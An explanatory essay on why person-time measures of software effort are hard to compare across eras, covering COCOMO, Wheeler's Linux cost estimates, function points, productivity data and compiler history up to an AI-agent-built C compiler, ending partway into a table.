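# Measuring AI coding capability in person-time: why software effort is hard to compare across eras and how to normalise it

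## What a person-hour of software work measures

Software effort is the human labour that goes into building or changing a program. People usually state it in person-hours, person-months or person-years, and managers have planned and priced projects in these units since at least the 1960s. Researchers and AI companies now use the same units to describe AI systems, such as by saying that a model completes a task that would take a skilled engineer two hours, or that it does "a week's work". The amount of software that a person can produce in an hour changes from decade to decade, so a figure in person-time means little without a description of the person, the tools and the starting point.

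In a hypothetical example, two developers spent a total of 3,000 hours in 2005 writing a program that prepares and sends invoices for a small wholesaler. In 2026, a competent developer using current open-source libraries but no AI would need 600 hours to build an equivalent. With an AI assistant, she builds it in 100. The wholesaler can honestly call it a 3,000-hour program, a contractor can quote 600 hours to replace it, and the developer can say that AI saved her 500 hours. The assistant made her six times faster. The fivefold drop from 3,000 to 600 hours came from two decades of better tools and libraries, and from having a finished program to copy. Dividing 3,000 by 100 and reporting a thirtyfold speed-up from AI wrongly credits the assistant with that drop as well.

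### Effort, duration, size and productivity

*Effort* here means hands-on human labour. Two people who each work 50 hours on a program put in 100 person-hours, whether they finish in a fortnight or a year. *Duration* is the calendar time from start to finish. COCOMO II, a revision of Barry Boehm's 1981 cost model, estimates both from a program's size. In a worked example in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), an average project of 100,000 lines takes about 587 person-months of effort and 30 months of duration, which implies an average staff of about 20.

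*Size* is most often measured in source lines of code (SLOC, or KSLOC for thousands of lines). What to count is a matter of convention. COCOMO II counts logical statements and leaves out operating systems, commercial libraries and off-the-shelf products. The main alternative is the function point, a weighted count of a program's inputs, outputs, files and queries.

*Productivity* is size divided by effort, so when size is measured in lines of code, the result depends on the programming language. By the conversion ratios in the manual, 100 function points come to 32,000 lines of basic assembly language, 12,800 lines of C or 5,300 lines of Java. If the assembly version takes 80 person-months and the Java version 20, the assembly team writes 400 lines per person-month and the Java team 265. The Java team's measured productivity is a third lower, although it delivers the same functions with a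 quarter of the labour. Comparing line-based figures across eras can therefore make the less productive era look like the more productive one.

Three more terms distinguish the three labels on the invoice program. *Historical effort* is the labour people spent when they first built something, including work on the parts they threw away. COCOMO II makes some allowance for this waste. An estimator who expects a team to deliver 100,000 instructions and discard another 20,000 enters the size as 120,000. In exploratory work, waste can be most of the total. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and also had an AI model estimate the labour behind each improvement.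 Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work per one-percent speed-up, though METR regards this number as very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, work that someone copying the winning changes today doesn't have to repeat.

*Replacement effort* is the labour needed to build an equivalent program with a stated set of tools and libraries. Any figure for it must specify those tools, since the invoice program's replacement effort is 600 hours without AI and 100 hours with it. The *base year* is the date whose tools the imagined builder may use. *Unassisted time* is how long a person would take with ordinary tools but no AI. Historical effort can in principle be found in records, but unassisted time usually has to be estimated, because a developer who has done a job with the assistant can't then do it for the first time without it.

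### What effort depends on

It helps to write effort as a function with all of its inputs showing:

$$E = f(D, Q, W, C, T, R, N)$$

*D* is the deliverable, *Q* its required quality, *W* the worker's skill and general experience, *C* the worker's context (what they already know about this codebase and this task), *T* the tools, *R* the code available for reuse, and *N* the team. Most published figures specify only two or three of these.

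The table below starts from the 600-hour rebuild by one competent developer without AI and changes one input at a time. The quality and worker rows use multipliers from COCOMO II. The other numbers are made up to show the direction of each change.

| Input changed | New condition | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | 600 |
| Deliverable | Add a second country's tax rules | 780 |
| Quality | A failure would cause a high financial loss | 660 |
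| Worker | Programmer at the 90th percentile of ability | 456 |
| Worker | Programmer at the 15th percentile | 804 |
| Context | The developer maintained the old program for years | 350 |
| Tools | An AI assistant | 100 |
| Reusable code | No outside libraries | 1,800 |
| Team | Four people share the work | 750 |

All of these rows are correct answers to "how long does it take to write the invoice program?" Effort also depends on who does the work. In the COCOMO II model, the difference between the 15th and 90th percentiles of programmer ability alone changes estimated effort by a factor of about 1.8. The same difference in ability among the analysts who set requirements and design changes the estimate by a factor of 2.

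Familiarity with the code can affect how long a software task takes more than is usually assumed. COCOMO II's adjustment for maintenance work adds at most 50% for a programmer who has never seen the code, and only if the code is obscure and badly structured. But in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on issues from METR's own repositories. The set of issues was small, and task length probably explains part of the gap between these figures. A newcomer on a year-long project learns the code once and uses that knowledge throughout, while on a small repair the learning can take up nearly all the time. Even so, an issue described as taking an hour could be one that takes a maintainer an hour but a newcomer a day.

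COCOMO II multiplies its adjustments together, on the assumption that each explains a separate part of the variation. This makes estimating convenient and may be roughly true of the projects used to calibrate the model, but it looks doubtful for AI assistants. An assistant that can explain an unfamiliar codebase should save a newcomer more time than it saves the maintainer, so the effect of *T* depends on *C*, and a speed-up measured on one kind of worker may not apply to another.

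### What tools and reusable code remove

A compiler removes the work of choosing machine instructions and keeping track of registers and memory addresses, and much of the rewriting needed to move a program to a different processor. A higher-level language lets the programmer express the same function in fewer statements. Open-source libraries remove the need to design, write and test whole components. Package managers make it easier to find, install and update those libraries and to reconcile their versions, and web search makes it faster to find documentation or the cause of an error message. AI assistants can draft code, write tests and explain what existing code does. Even with all these tools, someone still has to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

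Reusing code also takes effort. The USC Center for Software Engineering cites a study of nearly 3,000 reused modules at NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory, in which assessing, selecting and assimilating a component took about 5% of the effort of writing it. The effort rises steeply once a programmer alters the component. In a system of ten modules, changing two of them means rechecking 17 of the 45 interfaces between modules, and in the worst case modifying old code takes twice the effort of writing it from scratch.

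That is one reason why tools shrink some jobs far more than others. Another is arithmetic. If a tool makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the effort that remains is

$$\frac{E_{\text{new}}}{E_{\text{old}}} = (1 - f) + \frac{f}{s}$$

Suppose a tool makes writing code ten times faster. If a job is 90% writing code, 19% of the effort remains and the worker is about five times as fast. If a job is 30% writing code and the rest is meetings, diagnosis and testing, 73% of the effort remains and the worker is less than 1.4 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast tool would leave 70% of the effort in the second job.

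The conversion of an old COBOL program, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology used as a case study in 1991, shows the same thing with real code. Automatic translation handled 80% of the program, and the project took 35 person-months, compared with a COCOMO estimate of 152. The share that the tool could translate depended heavily on the target. It was 96% if the new version remained a batch program (one that processes its input in a single unattended run), 82% if it also had to use off-the-shelf sorting and database software, and only 50% if it had to become interactive. If the remaining hand work is proportional to the untranslated code, the interactive version needs more than twelve times as much of it as the simple batch version. There is therefore no single figure for how much translation tools sped up COBOL conversion, even for one program and one tool.

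COCOMO II rates as "very low" the level of tool support that the 1981 model called "nominal", or average, and adds 17% to estimated effort for it. That is a small difference for two decades of progress, mostly because of how the models count code. When a team buys a database instead of writing its own, the database drops out of the line count, so the saving appears as a smaller program and hardly affects the tool multiplier. *Cost Models for Future Software Life Cycle Processes*, an early description of COCOMO II, lists software built largely from off-the-shelf products among the kinds whose cost the 1981 model had growing difficulty estimating. A single factor for productivity growth since 1981 would have to combine the tool multiplier, the change in languages and the code that teams no longer write, and the mix differs from program to program.

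### Why people and months are not interchangeable

A software job that takes one person twelve months usually can't be done by twelve people in one month, though both count as twelve person-months. Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made the classic argument for this in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a job into parts and do them without communicating, which is seldom true of programming. Newcomers have to learn the system, usually from someone who would otherwise be doing useful work. Communication effort grows faster than headcount because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has 6 pairs and a team of twenty has 190. Some steps also have to wait for others, however many people are available. Brooks concluded that adding people to a late software project makes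 it later.

By COCOMO II's rough estimates, compressing a project to 75% of its normal schedule, the shortest its scale covers, raises effort by 43%, while stretching the schedule to 160% leaves effort unchanged. For the 100,000-line project above, finishing in 22 months instead of 30 would raise the total from 587 to about 839 person-months and the average staff from 20 to 38.

The historical effort of a big program includes a good deal of labour spent coordinating people. One developer rebuilding it alone would not repeat that labour, though she might never finish. The reverse problem arises with long AI tasks, where *I underestimated AI capabilities again* distinguishes the time one person would need alone from the calendar time a large team would need. Divisible work can also inflate a total. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour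 mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The problems take 1,000 person-hours in total, but solving them all does not show an ability to carry out a 1,000-hour project.

### Which hours, and whose

Sources also differ on how many hours make up a person-month. COCOMO II uses 152, which excludes holidays, vacations and weekends, while Kwa and colleagues use 167. The difference is about 10%, or 180 hours over a year. This is small beside the factors above, but easy to miss when comparing figures given in months.

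| Unit | Hours | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 8 | 1 |
| Calendar day | 24 | 3 |
| Working week | 40 | 5 |
| COCOMO II person-month | 152 | 19 |
| METR work-month | 167 | about 21 |
| Calendar week | 168 | 21 |
| Average calendar month | about 730 | about 91 |

Confusing working time with calendar time causes larger errors. A 24-hour task takes three eight-hour working days, so a reader who takes it for "one day" of work underestimates it by a factor of three. For months, the factor is between four and five.

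Person-hours do not include the AI's own running time. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate (usually half the time). It measures how hard a task is for people, so an AI with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete, largely because they often write code in one go and need to look up fewer things. METR does not publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company that serves the model.

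Running time can also exceed human time. If the developer of the invoice program kept several agents running overnight and they logged 250 hours in total, the effort in her rebuild would still be the 100 hours she spent instructing them, reading their code and fixing it. An agent left running for one calendar week logs 168 hours, which is within an hour of METR's work-month in the table, so a reader who saw only the number could mistake that week for a person-month of labour.

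## Pricing Linux by its lines of code

Nobody kept a common record of the hours that went into Linux. Thousands of developers, some paid and some not, wrote the programs in a Linux *distribution*, which bundles an operating system with compilers, desktop software, databases and other applications. According to the Linux Foundation's *Estimating the Total Cost of a Linux Distribution*, there is no single source for the cost because the development was collective.

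In *More Than a Gigabuck*, David A. Wheeler (2001) counted 30,152,114 lines of source code in Red Hat Linux 7.1 and from that count estimated the development effort at 95,469 person-months, or about 8,000 person-years. He estimated that developing the same system as proprietary software in the United States would have cost $1.07 billion in year-2000 dollars.

In 2008 the Linux Foundation applied his method to the Fedora 9 distribution. Linux Today's *204.5-Million Lines of Code Equals One Great Linux Distribution* reports the result as 204.5 million lines and $10.8 billion. Four years later the Debian developer James Bromberger used the same approach and counting tool to arrive at $19 billion for Debian. Wheeler (2012) noted this with approval in *Debian GNU/Linux = $19 billion*.

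All these totals are modelled costs of writing every line from scratch. They don't show how much effort went into the code, since nobody measured the hours, and they would greatly overstate the effort needed to replace it by a team allowed to use existing libraries.

### From source files to person-years

Wheeler first decided which code to count. He unpacked Red Hat's source packages with the company's own patches applied, then removed old versions of programs that Red Hat shipped alongside newer ones, and test versions where a stable version existed. His counting tool, sloccount, used checksums to find files with identical contents and counted only one copy of each, which removed 10,807 files. The tool also flagged 1,587 files as automatically generated, and Wheeler excluded them. This left 130,488 source files.

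A checksum only catches exact copies. If one project copies a file from another and changes a single line, both versions count in full. Wheeler knew of one large case, the remote-desktop program VNC, which contains a cut-down copy of an older X Window graphics system. He counted both because people had put work into each version.

Next he counted *physical* lines, meaning lines containing something other than blank space or comments. These are easy to count automatically in many languages, but the total changes if someone reformats the code. The count omits languages the tool couldn't handle, including JavaScript and PHP, as well as makefiles, the scripts that control how a program is built.

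Wheeler converted lines of code into estimated effort by applying Basic COCOMO, the simplest form of Boehm's 1981 cost model, to each program's source directory separately and adding up the results. The model covers design, coding, testing, management and documentation, but not initial planning and requirements. Wheeler argued that it applies reasonably well to open-source projects because they also need technical management, testing and some design documentation.

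The last step turns person-years into money:

$$7{,}955.75 \times \$56{,}286 \times 2.4 \approx \$1.07\text{ billion}$$

The salary is an average from a trade-magazine survey. The overhead factor of 2.4 covers offices, equipment and support staff, and came from conversations with two cost analysts. A factor of 2 would lower the estimate to $896 million, below the billion dollars in the paper's title. Adjusting the dollar figure for inflation with a price index does not change the person-years.

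Wheeler's output also includes a schedule of 6.5 years, which looks short for 8,000 person-years of work. It matches the model's figure for the largest component, the Linux kernel, alone, so it effectively assumes that separate teams build everything else at the same time. That would take an average staff of about 1,200.

### How COCOMO turns size into effort

Boehm developed COCOMO at the aerospace company TRW, where he directed software research, by fitting a curve to data from 63 completed projects. Its basic form has only one input:

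$$\text{person-months} = a \times \text{KSLOC}^{\,b}$$

The coefficients *a* and *b* depend on the class of project. In an *organic* project, an experienced team builds a familiar kind of product and has some freedom over the requirements. In an *embedded* project, the software must meet strict requirements and fit fixed interfaces, often alongside new hardware. *Semi-detached* projects lie in between.

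The table applies all three classes to 100,000 lines, roughly the size of the C compiler that Anthropic's Claude wrote in 2026. The last column gives the total if the same code forms ten independent programs of 10,000 lines each.

| Class | *a* | *b* | Person-months | Person-years | Person-months as ten programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 2.4 | 1.05 | 302 | 25 | 269 |
| Semi-detached | 3.0 | 1.12 | 521 | 43 | 395 |
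| Embedded | 3.6 | 1.20 | 904 | 75 | 571 |

The choice of class changes the estimate by a factor of three at this size, and by more for larger programs. Wheeler treated the whole distribution as organic, including the 2.4-million-line kernel. The kernel comes to 720 person-years at organic rates, about 1,550 at semi-detached rates and about 3,480 at embedded rates. It is a doubtful fit for the organic class, because Wheeler found that 57% of its code was drivers, which have to match the behaviour of particular devices exactly. Moving only the kernel to the embedded class would raise the estimate for the distribution by about a third.

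Even with the right class, the estimate for a single project can be far off. On a set of NASA projects, the basic model was roughly right on average and usually within a factor of three of the actual effort. Independent errors partly cancel in a sum over hundreds of programs, but an error in the coefficients doesn't, because it shifts every program's estimate in the same direction.

### One program or many

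An exponent above 1 means that effort grows faster than size, because bigger projects need more coordination and more work to fit the parts together. The total therefore depends on where the estimator draws the boundaries between programs. Splitting a program of size *S* into *n* equal, independent parts gives

$$n \times a\left(\frac{S}{n}\right)^{b} = a\,S^{\,b} \times n^{\,1-b}$$

Ten parts need 11% less effort than one program of the same total size if the exponent is 1.05, and 37% less if it is 1.20.

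If Wheeler had entered all 30 million lines as one organic program, he would have got about 121,000 person-months, or 10,100 person-years, which is 27% above his figure. Entering the same lines as one embedded program would have given about 71,000 person-years.

Summing the parts is the better choice, since the developers of the Emacs text editor had little need to coordinate with those of the MySQL database. Wheeler accepted that this approach slightly underestimates effort in the few cases where directories depend heavily on each other. It also makes the result depend on how the code is packaged. The KDE desktop and its common applications contain 1.7 million lines spread over many packages, while Mozilla's 2.1 million lines are in one. The formula therefore includes coordination effort across Mozilla's whole codebase, but only within each package for KDE.

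### Coefficients from the 1970s

The more serious difficulty is the age of the data. *An Analysis of Trends in Productivity and Cost Drivers over Years* (Nguyen, Huang and Boehm, 2010) dates the 63 original projects to the 1970s and early 1980s. Programmers on those projects worked in languages from assembly to PL/I and planned each project as a fixed sequence of stages. Wheeler used the coefficients derived from these projects to price code written up to 2001, some of it in Perl and Python.

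The formula has no term for the year, so the estimate would not change if better debuggers, faster computers and online documentation halved the labour behind each line. Wheeler's estimate is about $36 per line, and the Fedora 9 estimate, seven years later, is about $53. The increase can come only from higher salaries, a higher overhead factor or larger components, because the formula does not account for improvements in tools over those years.

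Wheeler knew about the newer COCOMO II model, but it requires a count of *logical* lines, which are statements in the language, however many physical lines they occupy. He had no affordable tool that could count these across so many languages.

COCOMO II would have let him describe the projects in more detail. Boehm's group fitted it to 161 projects and replaced the three classes with five ratings, which cover how familiar the product is, how flexible the requirements are, how thoroughly the team has resolved the architecture and its risks, how well the people involved cooperate, and how mature the organisation's process is. The ratings set the exponent *E*, and up to 17 multipliers then adjust the result:

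$$\text{person-months} = 2.94 \times \text{KSLOC}^{E} \times \prod_i EM_i, \qquad E = 0.91 + 0.01\sum_j SF_j$$

Here each *SF* is the score for one of the five ratings and each *EM* is a multiplier. With every multiplier at 1, a project of 100,000 logical lines takes 194 person-months if all five ratings are at their best and 832 if all are at their worst. Average ratings give 466. (The 587 person-months quoted earlier come from a worked example with a slightly higher exponent.)

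The multipliers partly account for differences between eras. The USC Center for Software Engineering rates experience separately for the type of application, the platform, and the language and tools. A team with two months of each needs three times the effort of a team with six years of each. The tool multiplier falls from 1.17 for the most basic tools to 0.78 for mature tools well integrated with the team's process, a factor of 1.5. The scale doesn't cover tools that didn't exist in 2000.

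Reused code goes in as a smaller number of *equivalent* new lines. The estimator enters the percentages of the design and code that will change, along with the integration work as a percentage of what new software of that size would need. These are combined as

$$AAF = 0.4 \times \text{design} + 0.3 \times \text{code} + 0.3 \times \text{integration}$$

and the model then adds allowances for choosing the component and for understanding it. Suppose a team adapts a 50,000-line library, changing 10% of the design and 20% of the code, with 30% of the usual integration work. *AAF* is 19%. With typical allowances for a reasonably clear library that the team knows somewhat, the figure rises to about 28%, so the library counts as roughly 13,800 new lines. Wheeler's method, which asks what it would cost to write everything, counts all 50,000.

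Recalibrating a model can change its estimates noticeably, even over a short time. An average project of a million lines needs about 7,050 person-months under the 1997 version of COCOMO II and about 5,850 under the 2000 version. Programmers probably did not become about 20% faster in three years, so part of the difference must come from which projects were in the data and how the researchers fitted the curve. The manual advises organisations to recalculate the constant 2.94 from at least five of their own projects. Wheeler could not do this for Linux because it requires records of effort, and he had used a model because those records did not exist.

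### Did programmers get faster?

Evidence from before AI assistants gives conflicting rates of productivity growth, so the old coefficients can't be corrected simply by applying one steady rate.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 341 projects from the COCOMO database, completed between 1970 and 2009, and found that productivity had risen noticeably. This is the most direct evidence that coefficients from the 1970s overprice later code. But organisations contributed their projects voluntarily, so some of the trend may reflect changes in who contributed and what they built.

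Data from QSM, a company that sells software-estimation tools and keeps a database of completed projects, look quite different. The fourth column below divides QSM's typical project size by its typical effort. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio of two typical values need not equal the typical ratio.

| Decade | New and modified lines | Person-hours | Lines per hour | QSM productivity index | Main language |
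|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 75,500 | 18,019 | 4.2 | 14.9 | COBOL |
| 1990s | 63,600 | 13,867 | 4.6 | 16.6 | COBOL |
| 2000s | 40,300 | 8,919 | 4.5 | 13.5 | Java |
| From 2010 | 29,600 | 10,500 | 2.8 | 14.4 | Java |

Lines per hour barely moved for three decades and then fell by more than a third. QSM's index peaked in the 1990s. Projects shrank throughout the period, and COCOMO's exponent implies that smaller projects should produce slightly more lines per hour, so it can't explain the fall.

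TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015), an article on QSM's data, links shorter schedules to the move towards smaller projects and to development in short, fixed periods. In a later edition of its study, QSM reports that formal measurement spread in the 1990s with the Capability Maturity Model, a scheme for grading organisations' development processes, and lost momentum when many teams adopted lighter methods. The companies that still submitted careful records in 2010 may therefore not resemble those that did so in 1995.

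The last column of the table also shows that COBOL needs more lines than Java for the same function, so some of the apparent decline in productivity could be an effect of measuring output in lines of code.

### Counting functions instead of lines

Function points were meant to measure a program's size independently of its programming language. The analyst looks at the program from the outside and counts five kinds of item: inputs, outputs, inquiries (requests that return an answer), files the program maintains, and files it shares with other systems. Each item gets a weight for its complexity. In the version COCOMO II uses, an input or inquiry of average complexity is worth 4 points, an output 5, an internal file 10 and a shared file 7.

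A small business program has 200 function points if it has 10 inputs, 10 outputs, 10 inquiries and 6 internal files, all of average complexity, plus 2 simple shared files at 5 points each. The count is the same whether the program is in C or Java, and an analyst can work it out from the specification before anyone writes code.

COCOMO takes lines of code as its input, so an estimator multiplies the points by the average number of lines per point in the chosen language. For the 200-point program, the USC manual's ratios give 25,600 lines of C, 18,200 of COBOL or 10,600 of Java. Basic COCOMO's organic formula then gives about 72 person-months in C and 29 in Java. The gap comes entirely from the conversion ratios, since the formula assigns about the same effort to a line in any language.

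Estimators also convert existing code into function points by dividing the number of lines by the ratio. Applying this to QSM's figures, with 91 lines per point for COBOL and 53 for Java, gives 46 function points per thousand hours in the 1980s, 50 in the 1990s, 85 in the 2000s and 53 from 2010. Between the first decade and the last, productivity fell by a third in lines of code but rose by about 15% in converted function points. The conversion is crude because real projects mix languages and the ratios date from 1996.

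Counting function points directly is better. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* did this for more than 600 projects at Finnish companies from 1978 to 2003, and called function points the "least bad alternative" for the purpose. Productivity improved markedly over the period, though unevenly and more slowly from the 1990s.

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time* uses data from a commercial scheme that helped Finnish companies estimate costs. It also corrects results in an earlier analysis that were wrong because of a clerical error.

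Function points work best for business software, where most of the work goes into moving data in and out, and they suit compilers and kernels badly. A compiler reads source files, writes object files and error messages, and consults some library files. Even if an analyst rates all of these as highly complex, one input, two outputs and one shared file add up to 30 function points. If the compiler has 100,000 lines of C, converting them at the standard ratio of 128 lines per function point gives 781. The direct count misses nearly all the difficulty, which lies in translating and optimising the code. The converted count is the line count in another unit, so a compiler with twice as many lines for the same job gets twice as many points.

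### When nobody typed the lines

Wheeler conceded that lines of code are a poor measure of functionality, because a good developer may find a simpler solution with fewer lines. He relied on the weaker claim that lines correlate with effort. That is plausible when people write code by hand, since each extra line takes time to write, test and fix, but it does not hold for generated code.

Cost modellers faced this problem long before AI assistants. The USC Center for Software Engineering says the goal of counting lines is to measure the intellectual work that goes into a program. For generated code, it counts the instructions a person gave the generator and ignores the output. *Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* instead weights lines by type, counting a new line as 1, a line in a heavily modified component as 0.65, a reused line as 0.15 and a generated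 line as 0.08.

For a program with 20,000 handwritten lines and 80,000 generated ones, Basic COCOMO's organic formula gives 302 person-months if every line counts fully. With the weights, the program counts as 26,400 lines and the estimate drops to 75 person-months. Applying the weights requires knowing which lines were generated. Wheeler found that hard to detect even in 2001, when he asked developers to label generated files at the top.

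Neither rule transfers easily to AI-written code. Counting a person's instructions would mean counting prompts, and nobody has calibrated COCOMO on prompts. A weight of 0.08 suits generators whose output people rarely need to read, but a developer may have to check an AI system's code line by line. The right weight would depend on how much of the code the developer reads and how often the code is wrong.

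Verbose code also distorts the estimate. Suppose an AI system writes 25,000 lines for a job that a careful programmer would do in 10,000, by repeating code and adding checks that can never fail. The organic formula gives 70 person-months for the longer version and 27 for the shorter one, although both work the same for a user. If a developer then spends a week removing 5,000 redundant lines, the estimate falls by about 15 person-months, even though she has put more work into the program.

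## Compilers from 1957 to 2026

Line counts don't measure what a program does, so another way to compare eras is to follow one kind of program. Compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run, are a good choice because people have written them since the 1950s and have sometimes recorded the labour. The recorded effort ranges from 18 person-years for IBM's first FORTRAN compiler to one semester for a compiler written by a student. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had written a C compiler in two weeks.

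### Eighteen person-years for FORTRAN

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957), written by the people who did the work, reports that FORTRAN had taken "two and one-half years and 18 man years" since the summer of 1954, which implies an average of about seven people. *Compilers*, a set of university course notes, repeats a popular belief that even a compiler for a very simple language took 30 person-years.

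If anything, 18 is a little low. Backus and colleagues gave the figure in February 1957, two months before IBM released the compiler, and the group was busy with users' bug reports until late that summer. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) also recalled that four people were already at work by May 1954.

Little of this labour went into the language, which the group made up as it went along. The hard part was producing fast programs. Earlier "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer by a factor of five or ten, mostly because they did floating-point arithmetic in software. The new IBM 704 did that arithmetic in hardware, so any other inefficiency would be obvious. Backus believed programmers might reject FORTRAN if its compiled programs ran at half the speed of handwritten code.

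Index registers were one reason the compiler took so long. The 704 had three, which programs used to step through arrays. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller had meant to choose the registers while translating each loop, but found this hard to do well. Backus suggested translating for an imaginary machine with unlimited registers, then fitting the result to the real one. That required three sections of the compiler that nobody had planned: one to estimate how often each stretch of code would run, one to assign the registers, and later one to merge the earlier output into a suitable form. In late 1954 and early 1955 the group told customers that the compiler was about six months away, and by Backus's account the estimate remained six months until April 1957.

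Laning and Zierler at MIT already had a much simpler compiler for algebraic formulas working by the spring of 1954, though it slowed their machine by a factor of about ten. Backus and colleagues wrote that their own system was basically simple and that most of its complexity came from trying to make its output efficient. If IBM had accepted a slowdown like MIT's, it would probably have needed far fewer than 18 person-years.

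### Why later compilers took less work

*My first fifteen compilers* (2017) describes a graduate course at Indiana University in spring 2009, in which a student built a compiler from a substantial subset of Scheme to x86-64 assembly. If the course took 12 hours a week for 15 weeks, the student spent 180 hours. The FORTRAN compiler took about 32,800 hours, at 152 hours per person-month. That is about 180 times as long, but the ratio does not measure a gain in productivity. The student had an existing language to translate, followed a course that added a few small steps each week, and did not have to persuade sceptical programmers that the compiled code was as fast as their own.

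Much of the fall in effort came early. *21 Algol 60 compilers in 1962* (2024) reviews a questionnaire that compiler writers answered two years after the ALGOL 60 language was published. The median compiler took 2 person-years. Most of the theory in today's textbooks came too late to explain this. Donald Knuth invented LR parsing, a standard method for analysing a program's grammar, in 1965, and algorithms for optimal code generation appeared from 1970.

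A settled specification is a better candidate explanation. The ALGOL teams could start from a published document, and they knew from FORTRAN that a compiler was feasible. They also built less, since fourteen of the compilers handled only a subset of the language, and Backus wrote that nobody matched FORTRAN's treatment of loops and arrays until the mid to late 1960s. The replies run from 0.25 person-years for what looks like a port of an existing compiler to 80 for a range of compilers on five machines.

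*Introduction*, a set of course notes, says compilers later became faster to write because languages were better understood, algorithms were known and tools existed for some phases of the work. The best-known tools are Lex and Yacc, both from 1975. Lex generates the code that splits source text into words and symbols, and Yacc generates a parser, which works out how they fit together. According to *Compilers ~ The Dragon Book*, a reader's notes on the standard 1986 textbook by Aho and co-authors, parsing had once taken a great deal of time but had become one of the easiest phases.

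Teaching changed accordingly. *Compiler Class* (2016) recalls pairs of students at Michigan State University spending a full academic year on a compiler without Lex or Yacc. By 1994, Cytron thought it important to reach code generation within one semester, and he left optimisation, the part that had taken IBM so much effort, for a second course (*SIGPLAN '94 Compiler Construction Tutorial*).

Faster machines and high-level languages removed some labour, but the saving is hard to see in the total effort per compiler. In the comments on *21 Algol 60 compilers in 1962*, Greg Hayes recalls a COBOL compiler that took ten people a year in 1967. His part alone was 20,000 lines of assembly language, written by hand on paper forms, and the team was lucky to get two compilations a day. James Lowden, who was writing a COBOL compiler in C++ in 2024, replies that he compiles it about 100 times a day.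 He needs to write only the *front end*, which analyses the source program, because the existing GCC compiler supplies the *back end*, which generates machine code. His unfinished project had by then taken about 8 person-years.

These are two people's recollections, and the 2024 compiler may well do far more than the 1967 one. Still, the two took about the same amount of labour, even though the 2024 project had fifty times as many compilations a day, a better language and a free back end. Presumably, most of the productivity gain was used to build a larger product.

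Optimisation still took a lot of work. One contributor to the newsgroup thread *How hard is it to write a compiler?* (2000) reported that about five people had taken about three years to replace an existing compiler's back end with a better one. That is about 15 person-years for half a compiler, nearly as much as the whole FORTRAN compiler took. Another contributor estimated that an optimiser meant to beat all others would take ten person-years or more, but thought that someone could adapt lcc, an existing C compiler, to a simple new machine in under a week if the compiled code didn't need to be fast.

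Prior experience also complicates the comparison. Wclodius (1999), in *Re: Shopping for a Compiler Project Idea*, put the minimum for a Fortran 95 compiler at about one person-year. He based this on the example of Malcolm Cohen, who wrote the first Fortran 90 compiler after several years of building tools to analyse Fortran 77 code. The estimate excludes those years, though they probably saved Cohen a good deal of work.

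### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes giving the job to 16 agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 that could edit files and run commands. They produced about 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. Using the model cost just under $20,000, or about 20 cents a line, compared with about $36 a line in Wheeler's estimate for Linux. The 20 cents excludes Carlini's time and the cost of training the model.

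According to Carlini, the compiler can build a bootable Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles large programs such as the PostgreSQL database and the FFmpeg video software, and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce one that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't build any large real project.

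By his account, Carlini wrote no compiler code, but he did a lot of other work. He asked for a compiler that had no outside dependencies, was compatible with GCC and supported several kinds of processor, and he specified some of the internal design. He wrote the program that restarted each agent when it finished a task. He found test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests for the kinds of mistake he noticed the agents making. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he built a system that checked every change.

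He says most of his effort went into this environment but does not say how many hours it took. Without that number, nobody can calculate a time savings factor, even if they agree on how long the compiler would have taken without AI.

GCC, the standard free C compiler, was part of the environment too. The agents could divide up a test suite, each taking a different failing test, but compiling the Linux kernel was a single job. All 16 kept running into the same bug, fixing it and overwriting each other's changes. Carlini therefore had GCC compile a random majority of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the agents could hand some of those files back to GCC and try again until they had narrowed down the fault. This let different agents work on different files. The FORTRAN group had no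 existing compiler for its language to check against.

Carlini also lists the compiler's limitations. For the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 machines, it calls GCC, because its own version exceeds 60 kilobytes and Linux's limit is 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still buggy, so he used GCC's for the demonstration video. The compiler also fails on some projects. The programs it produces are less efficient with every optimisation switched on than GCC's are with none. He tried hard to fix several of these problems but often broke something else.

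### Testing it against GCC

Three days after Anthropic's announcement, a personal blog post, *CCC vs GCC* (2026), compared the two compilers on identical virtual machines. Claude's compiler translated all 2,844 C files in a standard configuration of Linux 6.9 without an error. The build then failed at linking with about 40,000 undefined references, because some of the information the linker needed was wrong. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain why his kernel built and this one didn't.

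The blogger also compiled the SQLite database and ran 42 operations on it. The version from Claude's compiler gave correct results and passed all five tests for crashes and unusual inputs, but it was extremely slow. The table compares it with GCC's unoptimised output.

| Operation | GCC | Claude's compiler | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
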